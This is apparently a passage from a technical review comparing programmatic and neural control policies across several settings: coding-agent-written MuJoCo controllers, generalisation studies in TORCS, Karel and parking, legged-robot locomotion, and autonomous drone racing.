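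The steel result shows that the outcome of a search can depend heavily on luck. Only one of the 52 runs found the program that scored 55.5, and the typical run did worse than a person's quick attempt, a controller with three simple rules that scored 41.0. Siboni and colleagues did not train a neural policy, so their results show a large gap between the typical and best runs, but not whether using programs lowers performance on this task.

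Garnier and colleagues also found a search gap by giving an agent more information. On the cylinder task, the original program used a limited set of sensors and scored −0.124. When the agent could use measurements from the whole simulated flow, its best program scored worse, at −0.333. A program can ignore inputs it doesn't need, so as long as the original readings were still available, the extra data cannot have made the best possible program worse. It gave the agent more options to search through, and the agent did not find a program as good as the first.

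None of these comparisons measures the representation gap. The rise from 6.2 to 66.6 shows that the search had been missing good programs, but the best program in the class could still perform worse than a network. The eight flow-control wins are stronger evidence on that question, at least for those tasks and training budgets.

### The Ant and HalfCheetah controllers

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, May 2026) describes controllers that Codex wrote for two MuJoCo robots without training a network. One is Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints. Codex, running GPT-5.4, began with a rhythmic gait in which the left and right legs move half a cycle apart. A sine wave sets each joint's target angle, and a simple feedback rule pulls the joint towards it. This gait scored an average of 2,291 over five random starts.

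Codex then added feedback that keeps the robot's heading straight and retuned the gait, which brought the return to 3,025. Next it changed the shape of each hip's swing by adding harmonics, which are waves at two and three times the basic frequency:

$$\text{hip angle} = b + A_1 \sin\varphi + A_2 \sin(2\varphi + \delta_2) + A_3 \sin(3\varphi + \delta_3)$$

φ is the leg's position in its cycle, and the other letters are constants that Codex tuned. The return rose to 3,162. A broad search over the constants did not reliably improve on that.

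Until then, the program computed each action directly from formulas. Codex then added a form of MPC. At every step, the program uses a local MuJoCo model to test dozens of short sequences of small random corrections to the gait, and picks the best. The first version reached 3,635, and after more tuning the controller averaged 6,005 over five episodes, with a best of 6,146. A HalfCheetah controller that also combined gait rules with planning averaged 11,836.7.

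The HalfCheetah score is more than twice that of the distilled trees and well above the 8,898 of the best neural teacher in the distillation studies. But the comparison is weak evidence about search. The distilled trees and their teachers had no planner, and a network combined with the same planner might also do better. One of the Ant settings compared 48 sequences of eight steps, or 384 simulated steps for every real one, and Weng's log of environment steps includes only the real ones. On a physical robot, the planner's model would also be wrong in places.

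For Ant, the rise from 2,291 to 3,162 came from better search among gait formulas, if the harmonics count as part of the same class. Planning introduced a different class of program and accounts for nearly half of the final return, although much of the work after the return reached 3,635 was again search, this time among planners. For HalfCheetah, Weng gives no score without planning, so it is unclear how much of the trees' 44% loss a plain formula could recover.

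Weng says both scores are within the range of common deep RL results but ran no MuJoCo baselines. The HalfCheetah script uses version 5 of the task, which was not available to Bastani and colleagues in 2018, and returns may not be comparable across versions.

Weng's Atari experiments had stricter rules. The agents could not read the games' source code or train networks, and they ran without human hints on 57 games, with two kinds of input and three repeats of each. With the better input for each game, the programs' median score was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is the human baseline. Two implementations of PPO scored 0.80 and 0.98. Taking only the best single run for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18. This selection favors the programs, but the increase also shows how much the outcome depended on the run.

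The Atari results also show a likely limit of the policy class. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a long series of well-timed moves to earn even the first points. The best program scored 400 by replaying a fixed list of 86 moves. Weng thinks that an ordinary state machine has trouble with such long routes, and that the game needs programs with long-term memory and a way to recover when a step fails.

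### Programs that keep growing

A search can also raise the score with changes that make the program harder to read. The final Ant controller includes the gait, posture and contact feedback, speed adjustments, the planner and several rules for smoothing and reusing plans. Weng warns that a program that only grows will become a "big ball of mud" that nobody dares to touch. Planning makes the program even harder to read, as it does in any MPC controller. Such a program may achieve a higher return than the alternatives but offer little of the readability that people wanted.

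Simplifying the code during the search helps. Weng told the Atari agents to simplify their code after every new best score and check that the score held. Garnier and colleagues had their agents remove branches that made no difference. When they moved the falling-film program from five jets to ten, its structure stayed the same and only a few constants changed, such as the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8.

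Researchers have barely tested whether people understand the resulting programs. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review their programs. The students reported that they could understand the code, which is weaker evidence than showing that they could predict what it would do.

The best steel-rolling program illustrates the difference between losses due to programs themselves and losses due to the search for them. Its main logic fits on a page, yet it never finished 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one case, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining reduction exceeded the limit by 15 nanometres, so the program skipped its finishing step and issued a command for a 0.5 mm reduction. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated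 the command until the episode ended.

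## Are comparisons between programs and neural policies fair?

The best-known comparisons between programs and neural policies are unfair, some in favour of programs and others in favour of neural policies. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers using a racing simulator, a grid world and a parking task reported that programs handled unfamiliar conditions better than neural policies did, an ability usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the neural policies with a few changes, and most of the programs' advantage disappeared. The size of the remaining advantage depends largely on how one counts failed training runs.

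### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

The racing result comes from 2018 TORCS experiments by Verma and colleagues, whose programs were PID controllers combined with if/else statements. They trained a neural policy and a program on G-Track-1, an easy track, and another pair on Aalborg, a harder one. They then tested each pair on two new tracks.

| Trained on | Raced on | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
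| G-Track-1 | G-Track-1 | 54.3 s a lap | 61.6 s a lap |
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 100.6 s |
| G-Track-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 111.6 s |
| Aalborg | Aalborg | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 196.7 s |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 199.8 s |

A lap of Ruudskogen is 3,274 metres, so the neural policy crashed there about 40 metres before the end of its first lap.

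Much of the program's success probably came from driving slowly. On Aalborg it averaged about 59 km/h, while the neural policy averaged 85 km/h. At 59 km/h, a car can get round many corners where a faster car would leave the track, even if its controller has learned nothing general about racing.

The program also had help from people. Verma and colleagues gave the search a template that specified PID controllers and left it to find the numbers and the switching conditions. Without the template, the search found no program that could complete a race within its 12-hour limit. On G-Track-1, a plain PID controller without the if/else was almost as fast as the full program, with a lap time of 61.60 seconds compared with 61.56. The network had no template and had to learn how to drive from 29 sensor readings.

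In one test, they deliberately put the program at a disadvantage by making the engine-speed and track-position sensors, which the programs relied on, drop out at random. With the sensors blocked half the time, the program trained on G-Track-1 still drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. Slow driving alone can hardly explain a gap that large.

A year later, Verma and colleagues repeated the transfer test with their newer method, PROPEL, using 25 training runs and all 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. They counted a track as finished unless more than half the runs crashed. The PID programs finished 10 of the 20, decision trees 5 and the neural policy 2. But in eight of the pairings the policies were trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine 2, which most of the neural runs never learned to complete. The neural policy's failures in those eight reflect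 failed training and are little evidence about generalisation. In the other 12 pairings, the PID programs finished 5 and the neural policy 2.

PROPEL also had the advantage of starting from a hand-written PID controller. This controller took 313 seconds to lap G-Track, four times as long as the neural policy, but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained neural policies instead, its programs crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine 2, exactly as often as the networks. PROPEL's reliability on those tracks therefore came from the hand-written controller, not from the policy being a program.

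### A more cautious reward

The TORCS reward increases with speed along the track and decreases as the car strays from the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this reward, on a track with few sharp bends, had trained the network never to slow down. They halved the weight on speed and trained 30 neural policies on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg.

Only 13 of the 30 policies learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and 4 of the 15 a lap of Aalborg. Of the 13, about three-quarters also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. All four Aalborg policies finished both of their new tracks. But lap times on the training tracks went up.

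Some neural policies did generalise in TORCS, so it is possible, but this doesn't show that neural training is as dependable as the program search. All three programs from NDPS, the 2018 method, finished their new tracks, whereas only about a third of all the neural runs on G-Track-1 and a quarter of those on Aalborg did. Under the 2019 rule, which counts every run, the neural policy would be recorded as crashing on all four new tracks.

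In simulation, though, failed training runs can be discarded with little loss. An engineer who kept only the policies that could lap Aalborg would have ended up with four that generalised, after training about four times as many as needed. That extra training would be much harder to justify if each run took a week or damaged a robot.

Rajabpour and colleagues go further and conjecture that the programs generalised because the search for programs was too weak to find a fast, risky policy. The 2019 trees partly support this. They lapped G-Track as fast as the networks (78.3 seconds against 78.8) and transferred less well than the slower PID programs across the 20 pairings. But the trees trained on G-Track still finished E-Road, where most of the equally fast networks crashed. Failed training may again explain part of that difference, since 24% of the networks crashed on G-Track itself, compared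 with only 4% of the trees.

### What each policy can see

In the Karel grid world, the main fairness problem was that programs and neural policies could receive different inputs. On stair-climbing and maze-escape tasks, LEAPS, the early program-search system, found programs on 8×8 or 12×12 grids that also worked perfectly on 100×100 grids, where neural policies scored between 0 and 0.04 out of 1. The programs could test only the cells next to the robot, for example whether the way ahead was clear, while one of the networks took in the whole grid. A rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" is much easier to find from the local view than from thousands of cells.

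However, a recurrent network, which has memory, still failed on the large grids when given the same local tests. Rajabpour and colleagues succeeded with a simpler network that had no memory but received the local tests and its own last action. The last action matters because a step can look the same whether the robot is going up or down the stairs.

This network scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks, on both small and large grids. On the fifth, Harvester, the robot must collect a marker from every cell, and the network scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one. The limit of 10,000 steps explains part of this drop, but most of it remains unexplained. The large grid has roughly 10,000 markers, and each takes at least one step to reach and another to pick up, so even a perfect policy would run out of steps about halfway. Programs also did badly on Harvester. LEAPS scored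 0.45 on the small grid, half the score of a network that could see the whole grid, so a restricted view helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

The new comparison was also uneven, because Rajabpour and colleagues tuned their network but did not retune LEAPS. They tried 216 combinations of training settings for the network, with three runs of each, and compared the best combination with the published LEAPS results. LEAPS was a weak representative of program search anyway, since the hill climbing of Carvalho (2024) outperforms it.

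Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task meant to show the strengths of programs, a maze with corridors so wide that following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores a map outward from the start. The program scored 1.00 on 20×20 and 100×100 mazes, while a recurrent network averaged about 0.1 on both. But the program reads the positions of the goal and every wall from the simulator, whereas the problem as they describe it is for a robot that senses only the cells around it. The experiment therefore shows that a planner with a map beats a network without one, which few people would dispute. The program's result also comes from a single run, compared with 30 for the network.

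### Counting the runs that failed

In the parking task from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020), the program was a state machine for leaving a tight parking space. The gaps were narrower in testing than in training. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and kept the run that performed best in training. The state machine they kept solved the narrower gaps perfectly, but the neural policy did not.

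Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported every run. They trained their neural policies with DQN, a deep RL method that estimates the value of each action in a short list.

| | Program, training gaps | Program, narrower gaps | Network, training gaps | Network, narrower gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved all 100 starting positions | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
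| Average share of positions solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |

Which type of policy looks better in this table depends on the measure. The network's average success rate in the narrower gaps is two percentage points higher. Two program runs were perfect and no network runs were, but there were twice as many program runs. If policy type made no difference and two of the 45 runs succeeded, both would be programs about 44% of the time. In TORCS, counting only the runs that had mastered the training track made the networks look good. The same measure favours programs here, because both state machines that mastered the training gaps also mastered the narrower ones, and none of the six networks did. These numbers are tiny, but they are the best evidence in any of the three cases that the form of the policy matters.

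Inala and colleagues had tried another remedy, training the network on the narrow gaps too. Its test performance rose at first and then fell, because the wider range of gaps made training less successful.

### Expressivity and discoverability

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues changed the emphasis of their paper when they revised it for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The 2025 version was titled *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. The new version is titled *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, and in its abstract they attribute much of the gap between programs and neural policies to uncontrolled differences between the experiments. In 2025 they judged that programs generalised slightly better at parking, but in the 2026 abstract they list parking among the tasks where neural policies can match or exceed programs. The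 2025 figures support the newer claim for average success but not for perfect runs.

The revision also adds a criterion. A representation makes OOD generalisation possible if two things hold:

- its policy class contains a policy that generalises (expressivity)
- the search algorithm can find that policy (discoverability)

These closely resemble the representation gap and the search gap, but they concern performance in unfamiliar conditions. In TORCS, programs and neural networks can both represent a careful driving policy. With the original reward, the neural search found a fast policy instead, while the cautious reward allowed it to find a careful one.

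The criterion is useful because it stops people from blaming a representation for a bad training run. But it requires only that a success can happen, with no minimum rate, so four successes in 15 satisfy it and one in a thousand would too. Discoverability also depends on how much help people give, since the TORCS programs were not discoverable in 12 hours without the PID template.

### Budgets, tasks and old baselines

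Time budgets are hard to compare even within one experiment. NDPS starts from a trained neural policy, so the total time to produce its program includes the time spent training the network. In the parking task, the state machine learned from a teacher that could use an exact model of the car's motion, while the original neural policy learned by trial and error. Inala and colleagues defended this comparison by arguing that the network already did almost perfectly in training, so a more efficient method would not have fixed its failures in the test. That is reasonable, although a different method might have found a different policy.

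The choice of task can decide the result in advance. Inala and colleagues openly chose problems where the robot must repeat a simple behaviour, and none of them needed a state machine with more than four modes. The wide-corridor maze also favours programs, because it requires a queue, which programs have and networks struggle to learn. Racing for the fastest lap on a single familiar track suits a network, because it rewards fine adjustment and includes no new bends, where overconfidence would hurt performance.

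The neural baselines are also old. Verma and colleagues used DDPG, an algorithm from 2015, partly because two alternatives failed to complete the tracks. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten (2026) reports that a single neural policy generalised reliably to 100 unfamiliar vehicles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Those tests vary the car and include no programs, so they don't reverse the TORCS result. But they make it unsafe to conclude from the 2018 crashes that networks in general can't race in unfamiliar conditions.

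None of the three cases involved hardware. The parking car follows a simple steering model with no randomness, and the Karel robot moves exactly one cell at a time. The TORCS program steered more smoothly than the network, with steering commands that varied about a quarter as much. That might be an advantage on a real car, but lap times don't measure smoothness.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

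Before accepting that one kind of policy beats the other, a reader can check the following:

- Both policies receive the same observations, including any record of past readings and actions, and neither reads the simulator's hidden state.
- The researchers disclose what people supplied to each side, such as templates, starting controllers, demonstrations, ready-made skills and specially designed rewards.
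- Each side gets a comparable budget for training and tuning. A distilled program's budget includes the training of its teacher.
- The results cover every run, and the researchers choose the final policy without looking at the test conditions.
- The comparison reports speed alongside success, so that caution does not pass for generalisation.
- The tasks include some that suit each side.
- Both methods are current at the date of the comparison.
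- Claims about real robots rest on trials with real robots, or at least on simulations with realistic delays, noise and sensor faults.

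## Why did learned controllers overtake engineered ones in legged robots?

On real four-legged robots, learned controllers overtook engineered ones between 2019 and 2022. The engineered controllers relied on simplified models of the robot and the ground, and they tended to fail when a foot slipped, sank or caught on something. Networks trained in varied simulations performed much better in these conditions. Engineered planners kept an advantage where safe footholds are scarce, and several recent controllers that combine planning with learning outperform either approach alone.

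### The engineered stack

A conventional walking controller splits the job among layers, which pass each other physical quantities such as forces and foot positions. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, describe a modern version for a simulated Unitree Go2, a 15 kg quadruped. Its main parts are typical:

| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
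|---|---|---|
| State estimator | Estimates the body's speed and tilt, and often which feet are on the ground | Feet that don't slip, and reliable detection of contact |
| Gait scheduler | Sets when each foot lifts and lands | Ground at the expected height |
| Footstep rule | Chooses where each foot lands | A usable surface at that spot |
| MPC | Plans the forces between feet and ground | A simplified model that is close to the real robot |
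| Whole-body control | Turns forces and foot paths into joint torques | Enough grip, and motors that deliver the torque |

The gait scheduler is little more than a clock. In their trot, diagonal pairs of legs take turns, and each foot normally spends 0.2 seconds on the ground and 0.2 in the air. The footstep rule is also simple. When the robot walks straight, it puts the foot ahead of the hip's predicted position by

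$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} v T + k\,(v - v_{\text{cmd}})$$

where v is the body's speed, v_cmd the commanded speed, T the 0.2 seconds on the ground and k = 0.03 seconds. At a commanded 0.8 m/s, d is 8 cm. If a shove adds 1 m/s, d grows to 21 cm and the longer step helps to catch the robot. The rule caps d at 30 cm, which it reaches at about 2.5 m/s.

*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an MPC for the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot of about 25 kg. The controller plans 12 time steps ahead and looks for motions and ground forces that keep the body near its commanded speed and height. The sideways force on a planted foot may not exceed the downward force times a friction coefficient, and a foot in the air can't push at all. To save computing time, the model leaves out the torque at each joint and collisions between the robot's own legs. The timing of the footsteps is fixed.

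*DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) lists the assumptions that cause the most trouble for such a plan: perfect state estimation, an unobstructed view of the terrain, known contacts, no slipping and perfect execution. Planners update between 5 and 100 times a second but, according to Jenelten and colleagues, "do not plan fast enough to catch up with the errors they are making".

Engineers added state machines to legged robots' controllers to detect slips and trapped feet and trigger scripted reflexes. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that these state machines grew more complex with every new scenario, were hard to maintain and still missed unusual cases.

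### ANYmal, 2019 to 2022

Much of the early evidence comes from one laboratory at ETH Zurich and its work with ANYmal, a quadruped the size of a medium dog. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained networks entirely in simulation and compared them on the real robot with its best engineered controller. Dario Bellicoso, lead author on that engineered controller, also co-wrote the 2019 study, so the baseline was probably run competently. A year later, Lee and colleagues tested a learned controller in a forest. It used no cameras, only joint sensors and an inertial sensor.

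| Year | Measure on the real robot | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Average error in following speed commands | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| 2019 | Average mechanical power | 97.3 W | 78.1 W |
| 2019 | Top speed | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2020 | Speed on moss | 0.199 m/s | 0.452 m/s |
| 2020 | Speed in mud | 0.197 m/s | 0.338 m/s |
| 2020 | Cost of transport on moss | 0.625 | 0.423 |
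| 2020 | Cost of transport in mud | 0.931 | 0.692 |

Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, so lower is better.

The 2019 power figures somewhat overstate the network's advantage because the engineered controller was using a flying trot, its only gait that could reach 1 m/s. Its most efficient gait, a slower walk, used about as much power as the network did at that slower speed, although it followed speed commands less accurately.

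The 2020 figures understate the difference because they cover only the stretches where the robot stayed upright under the engineered controller. When it fell, a person set it back on its feet. The engineered controller has no recorded speed in thick vegetation, where the learned controller averaged 0.248 m/s and never failed. With a 10 kg load, which it had never carried in training, the learned controller could handle steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the engineered one could not handle any. The learned controller also replaced an engineered one in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground spaces, where it drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

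*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) added vision. ANYmal hiked 2.2 km up and down a Swiss mountain in 78 minutes without a fall, and climbed 30.5 cm steps. It walked at 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for the baseline. That baseline was the blind network from 2020, so the researchers were by then measuring progress against learned controllers. According to *Paper published in Science Robotics*, a post on a co-author's website (vladlen.info), the controller also ran all the legged robots of the team that won the DARPA contest.

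### Why training in simulation worked

ANYmal's joints contain springs, and its motors respond with delays that are hard to describe in equations. Hwangbo and colleagues recorded the joints for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. The network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, against 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor. They then trained a walking policy in a simulator that used this network, and the policy worked on the real robot. Policies trained with the ideal motor, or with a hand-built model that had taken more than a week to tune, fell before completing a single step.

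An engineered controller could in principle use the same motor model, but the model would slow down the planning that MPC does while the robot moves. The trained policy takes 25 microseconds to choose an action.

Randomising the simulation helped compensate for the model's remaining errors. In 2019 the policy trained on 30 versions of ANYmal whose parts varied in mass by up to 15%. In 2020 Lee and colleagues also varied the terrain, using software that kept selecting ground the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. They first trained a teacher policy that received the exact shape and friction of the ground. They then used DAgger to train a student policy to produce the same actions from a history of joint and inertial readings. Although all the simulated ground was rigid, the student later walked through mud, snow and running water.

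Learned controllers produced some behaviour that nobody had specified. When ANYmal's left front foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, the robot lifted that foot up to 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. It also responded when an obstacle hit the middle of its shin, which a scripted reflex triggered by foot contact would have missed. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy to get up after a fall, and it succeeded from all nine starting poses, including one almost upside down. Getting up is very difficult for a planner because any part of the body may touch the ground, and a planner needs the possible contact points chosen in advance.

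Learned controllers still needed engineering by hand. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needed about two days to tune the rewards for walking, compared with months to develop a conventional controller for each new manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues' network only adjusted the output of a hand-written function that moves each foot up and down. The function's base rate of 1.25 steps a second came from an earlier engineered controller.

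### Comparisons since 2025

*Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared the two methods on a simulated Unitree Go1. The learned policy coped better with pushes from the front and back and had a lower cost of transport (1.77, against 2.99 for MPC). MPC coped better with sideways pushes and recovered better after the robot's body had touched the ground. The conditions were atypical for both methods. The policy trained for only a million steps on flat ground, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues could simulate about 250 million steps in four hours. MPC planned with the same simulator that tested it, so its model was unrealistically accurate.

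In the clearest recent result on hardware, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that ran Boston Dynamics' Spot at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its default controller (*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*). They matched the simulator to the robot by tuning only eight numbers for joint friction and motor limits. But the default controller was designed for a commercial product, and Boston Dynamics may have good reasons to keep its customers' robots slow. The result therefore shows that Spot's legs can move this fast, but it is little evidence of how fast a good MPC could run them.

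Jeon and colleagues compared MPC, a network trained from scratch, and MPC with a learned correction added to its leg torques. The combination reached the highest reward, and it crossed uneven ground where MPC alone soon failed because its feet landed earlier or later than planned. The learned torques generally opposed those of the MPC, particularly just before a foot was due to land, when a fixed timetable is most likely to be wrong. The network trained from scratch may have been a weak baseline, though, because Jeon and colleagues deliberately kept the rewards simple, while Miller and colleagues used 16 kinds of reward and penalty.

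Banuş and colleagues replaced the MPC with a network that also adjusted the rest of the stack, including footholds, body height and stepping rate. Whole-body control still computed the torques. In simulation, across 60 combinations of push direction and strength, the robot stayed up in 77.29% of trials with the network and 50.35% with the original stack. When they retrained the controller without each kind of adjustment in turn, removing the foothold adjustments reduced performance most. The 30 cm cap may partly explain this, since it also applied to the original stack, while the network could move a foothold by up to 50 cm more. Training had also exposed the network to pushes of up to 3 m/s, but nobody had retuned the original stack for them.

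Some evidence favors engineered controllers. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) shows that a standard model-predictive control (MPC) algorithm, running in real time with a full model of the robot, can make a real quadruped walk on two legs and a full-sized humanoid walk. MPC therefore no longer needs the drastic simplifications that limited many earlier controllers. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) notes that learned walking has had limited success on quadrupeds with high inertia.

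### Planned footholds, learned legs

Networks have trouble with terrain that offers few footholds. Early in training the robot moves more or less at random, so it almost never crosses a row of stepping stones and earns hardly any reward to learn from. A planner can instead search a map for footholds.

Jenelten and colleagues combined planning and learning in Deep Tracking Control (DTC). A planner chooses the footholds and the timing, and a network trained to hit those footholds moves the legs. Training took two weeks with more than 4,000 simulated robots. They tested DTC on ANYmal against two engineered planners and two learned policies, including the 2022 controller from the mountain hike.

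The 2022 controller could not cross a 10 cm gap. At the test's slow speed, it didn't avoid the gap, and its hind legs fell in. DTC crossed the same gap in all ten attempts, then crossed four consecutive 60 cm gaps in all four attempts. On a floor with a hidden gap, both planners failed in all five trials each, because the robot's motion no longer matched the plan and the scripted reflexes could not save it. DTC crossed it in all five of its trials.

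The learned policies did worse than DTC partly because they had trained on different terrain. When Jenelten and colleagues retrained one of them on DTC's terrain in simulation, it matched DTC on stairs and rough slopes but remained notably worse on stepping stones, beams and gaps. DTC's planner accounts for much of the remaining difference.

A planner can also help train a policy that then runs without it. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026), humanoid policies trained with MPC guidance withstood pushes better in every tested direction than a policy trained by RL alone.

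### Walking with a dozen numbers

All these controllers are complicated, but basic walking needs surprisingly little. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint with a sine wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

q is the joint's target angle, and a, φ and b set the size, timing and centre of its swing. The phase θ advances at one rate while the joint swings forward and at another while it pushes back. The formula contains no sensor readings, so a computer can work out the whole motion before the robot moves.

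An optimiser tuned about a dozen numbers in a sine-wave controller for each of five MuJoCo robots, including Ant and HalfCheetah. Across the five tasks, these controllers did about as well as PPO and worse than SAC, a stronger deep RL algorithm. Tuning the HalfCheetah controller took 2 minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC.

On a real cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints, the order reversed. SAC's policy ran at 0.81 m/s in simulation but only 0.04 m/s on the robot, because it sent jerky commands that the motors could not follow. The sine waves reached 0.55 m/s in simulation and 0.36 m/s on the robot, the fastest walk recorded on it. However, Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out randomisation and reward design, and the simulator did not model the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues had needed all three to get ANYmal walking. The experiment shows that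 a smooth, simple gait needs little of the preparation that deep RL depends on.

Sine waves without feedback can't respond to a push, and their performance dropped when Raffin and colleagues applied random forces. A fixed rhythm is also a poor fit for changing terrain. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, used deep RL with networks of oscillators to learn 11 gaits, and each was best for at least one combination of terrain, speed and performance measure.

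### What kind of program lost

The engineered controllers that learned ones outperformed on ANYmal were programs in a broad sense, but they were long. To predict what the robot would do when a foot caught on a root, an engineer would have to work through a contact detector, an optimiser and a state machine with many special cases.

Engineered controllers also lost for several reasons, which none of the experiments separates. Unreliable contact detection is an interface gap. Simplified models and fixed timetables restrict what a controller can do, so they may have caused a representation gap, although newer full-model MPC suggests that this gap was partly due to the limits of the computers available at the time. The months of hand-tuning were a slow search by a few experts, which probably missed better controllers.

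Raffin and colleagues allowed their program and their network a million simulated steps each. The ANYmal studies instead compared networks trained on huge amounts of simulated experience with controllers that people had tuned by hand. They therefore don't show how well a program would cross mud or moss if a modern search method, such as the coding agent that wrote a gait for the simulated Ant, had the same simulator and amount of practice as the networks.

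## Why did reinforcement learning beat optimal control in drone racing?

A racing drone must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. In 2023, networks trained with RL beat the best optimal-control systems at this, mainly because engineers had built those systems to follow a line planned in advance. By 2024, a model predictive controller with more freedom to choose its line was almost exactly as fast as the network on the same track, and it crashed less. But it needed a desktop computer and an arena with tracking cameras. The winner of the main 2025 race, which banned outside tracking, used a learned controller.

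### Following a line or heading for the next gate

The fastest lap can be computed by finding the motor commands that minimise the total time, given the drone's physics, its maximum thrust and the positions of the gates. This takes hours with a full model of the drone, but the drone needs a new command every few hundredths of a second. Engineers therefore split the job between a planner, which works out a route before the flight, and a controller, which follows it in the air.

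In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues compared two versions of this design with a neural policy that had no planner.

In trajectory tracking, the plan specifies the drone's ideal position, speed and tilt at every moment, and MPC keeps the drone as close to the plan as possible. This is fragile at racing speed. A drone flying at 20 m/s that falls 0.1 seconds behind is two metres from where it should be. It may have no spare thrust to catch up, or cut a corner and hit a gate. Fixed footstep timing causes similar trouble for legged robots.

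Contouring control keeps the route but drops the timetable. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) adapted it to fast drones from earlier work on machine tools and cars. At each step, the controller minimises

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \left( \|e_k\|_Q + \|\omega_k\|_R \right) - \rho\,\theta_N$$

where e is the drone's distance from the path, ω its rotation speed and θ the distance it will have covered along the path by the end of the planning horizon. Q, R and ρ set how much each term counts. A high ρ produces a fast drone that strays from the path, and a low one a slow drone that stays on it.

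The neural policy had no path at all. Its reward at each step was

$$r_k = \|g - p_{k-1}\| - \|g - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where g is the centre of the next gate and p the drone's position. A drone that closes from 10 metres to 9.7 metres earns 0.3, minus a small penalty for spinning. A crash costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10.

### The 2023 results

The test track has seven gates and is named after its hardest manoeuvre, the Split-S, in which the drone flies through a high gate and immediately dives back through another directly below it. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them with that model, in a more realistic aerodynamic simulator and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 starting positions and a control delay of 40 milliseconds.

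| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Both engineered methods were faster than the network when the physics matched their model, but even then the drone often crashed because Song and colleagues had randomly varied the thrust and drag. With trajectory tracking, the real drone crashed immediately after launch.

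The success rates exaggerate the network's lead, because engineers can make both older methods reliable by slowing them down. In earlier work on the same track, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time and averaged 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control, tuned more cautiously by an expert, averaged 5.8 seconds. These laps took 8% to 14% longer than the network's 5.35 seconds, but the network failed in 15% of its real trials.

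Song and colleagues also built a 0.52 kg drone with a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight. Flown by a neural policy, it reached 108 km/h and an acceleration of 12.58 g, and completed all 15 laps. In June 2022, a policy trained for ten minutes in simulation beat three champion pilots in time trials. A motion-capture system with cameras around the arena gave the policy nearly perfect measurements of the drone's position. The pilots did not have these measurements and reacted more slowly.

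### A better objective or a better optimiser?

Song and colleagues argue that RL won because it optimised a better objective, and that it was no better at optimising. They tested this with two experiments.

In the first comparison, MPC and RL had the same objective, to follow the timetable, and MPC followed it more closely. Both finished a lap in about 4.9 seconds with the simple model, and both failed in the realistic simulator. In the second comparison, RL was used to train one network to follow the timetable and another to make progress through the gates, without randomising the physics for either. In the realistic simulator, the timetable network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

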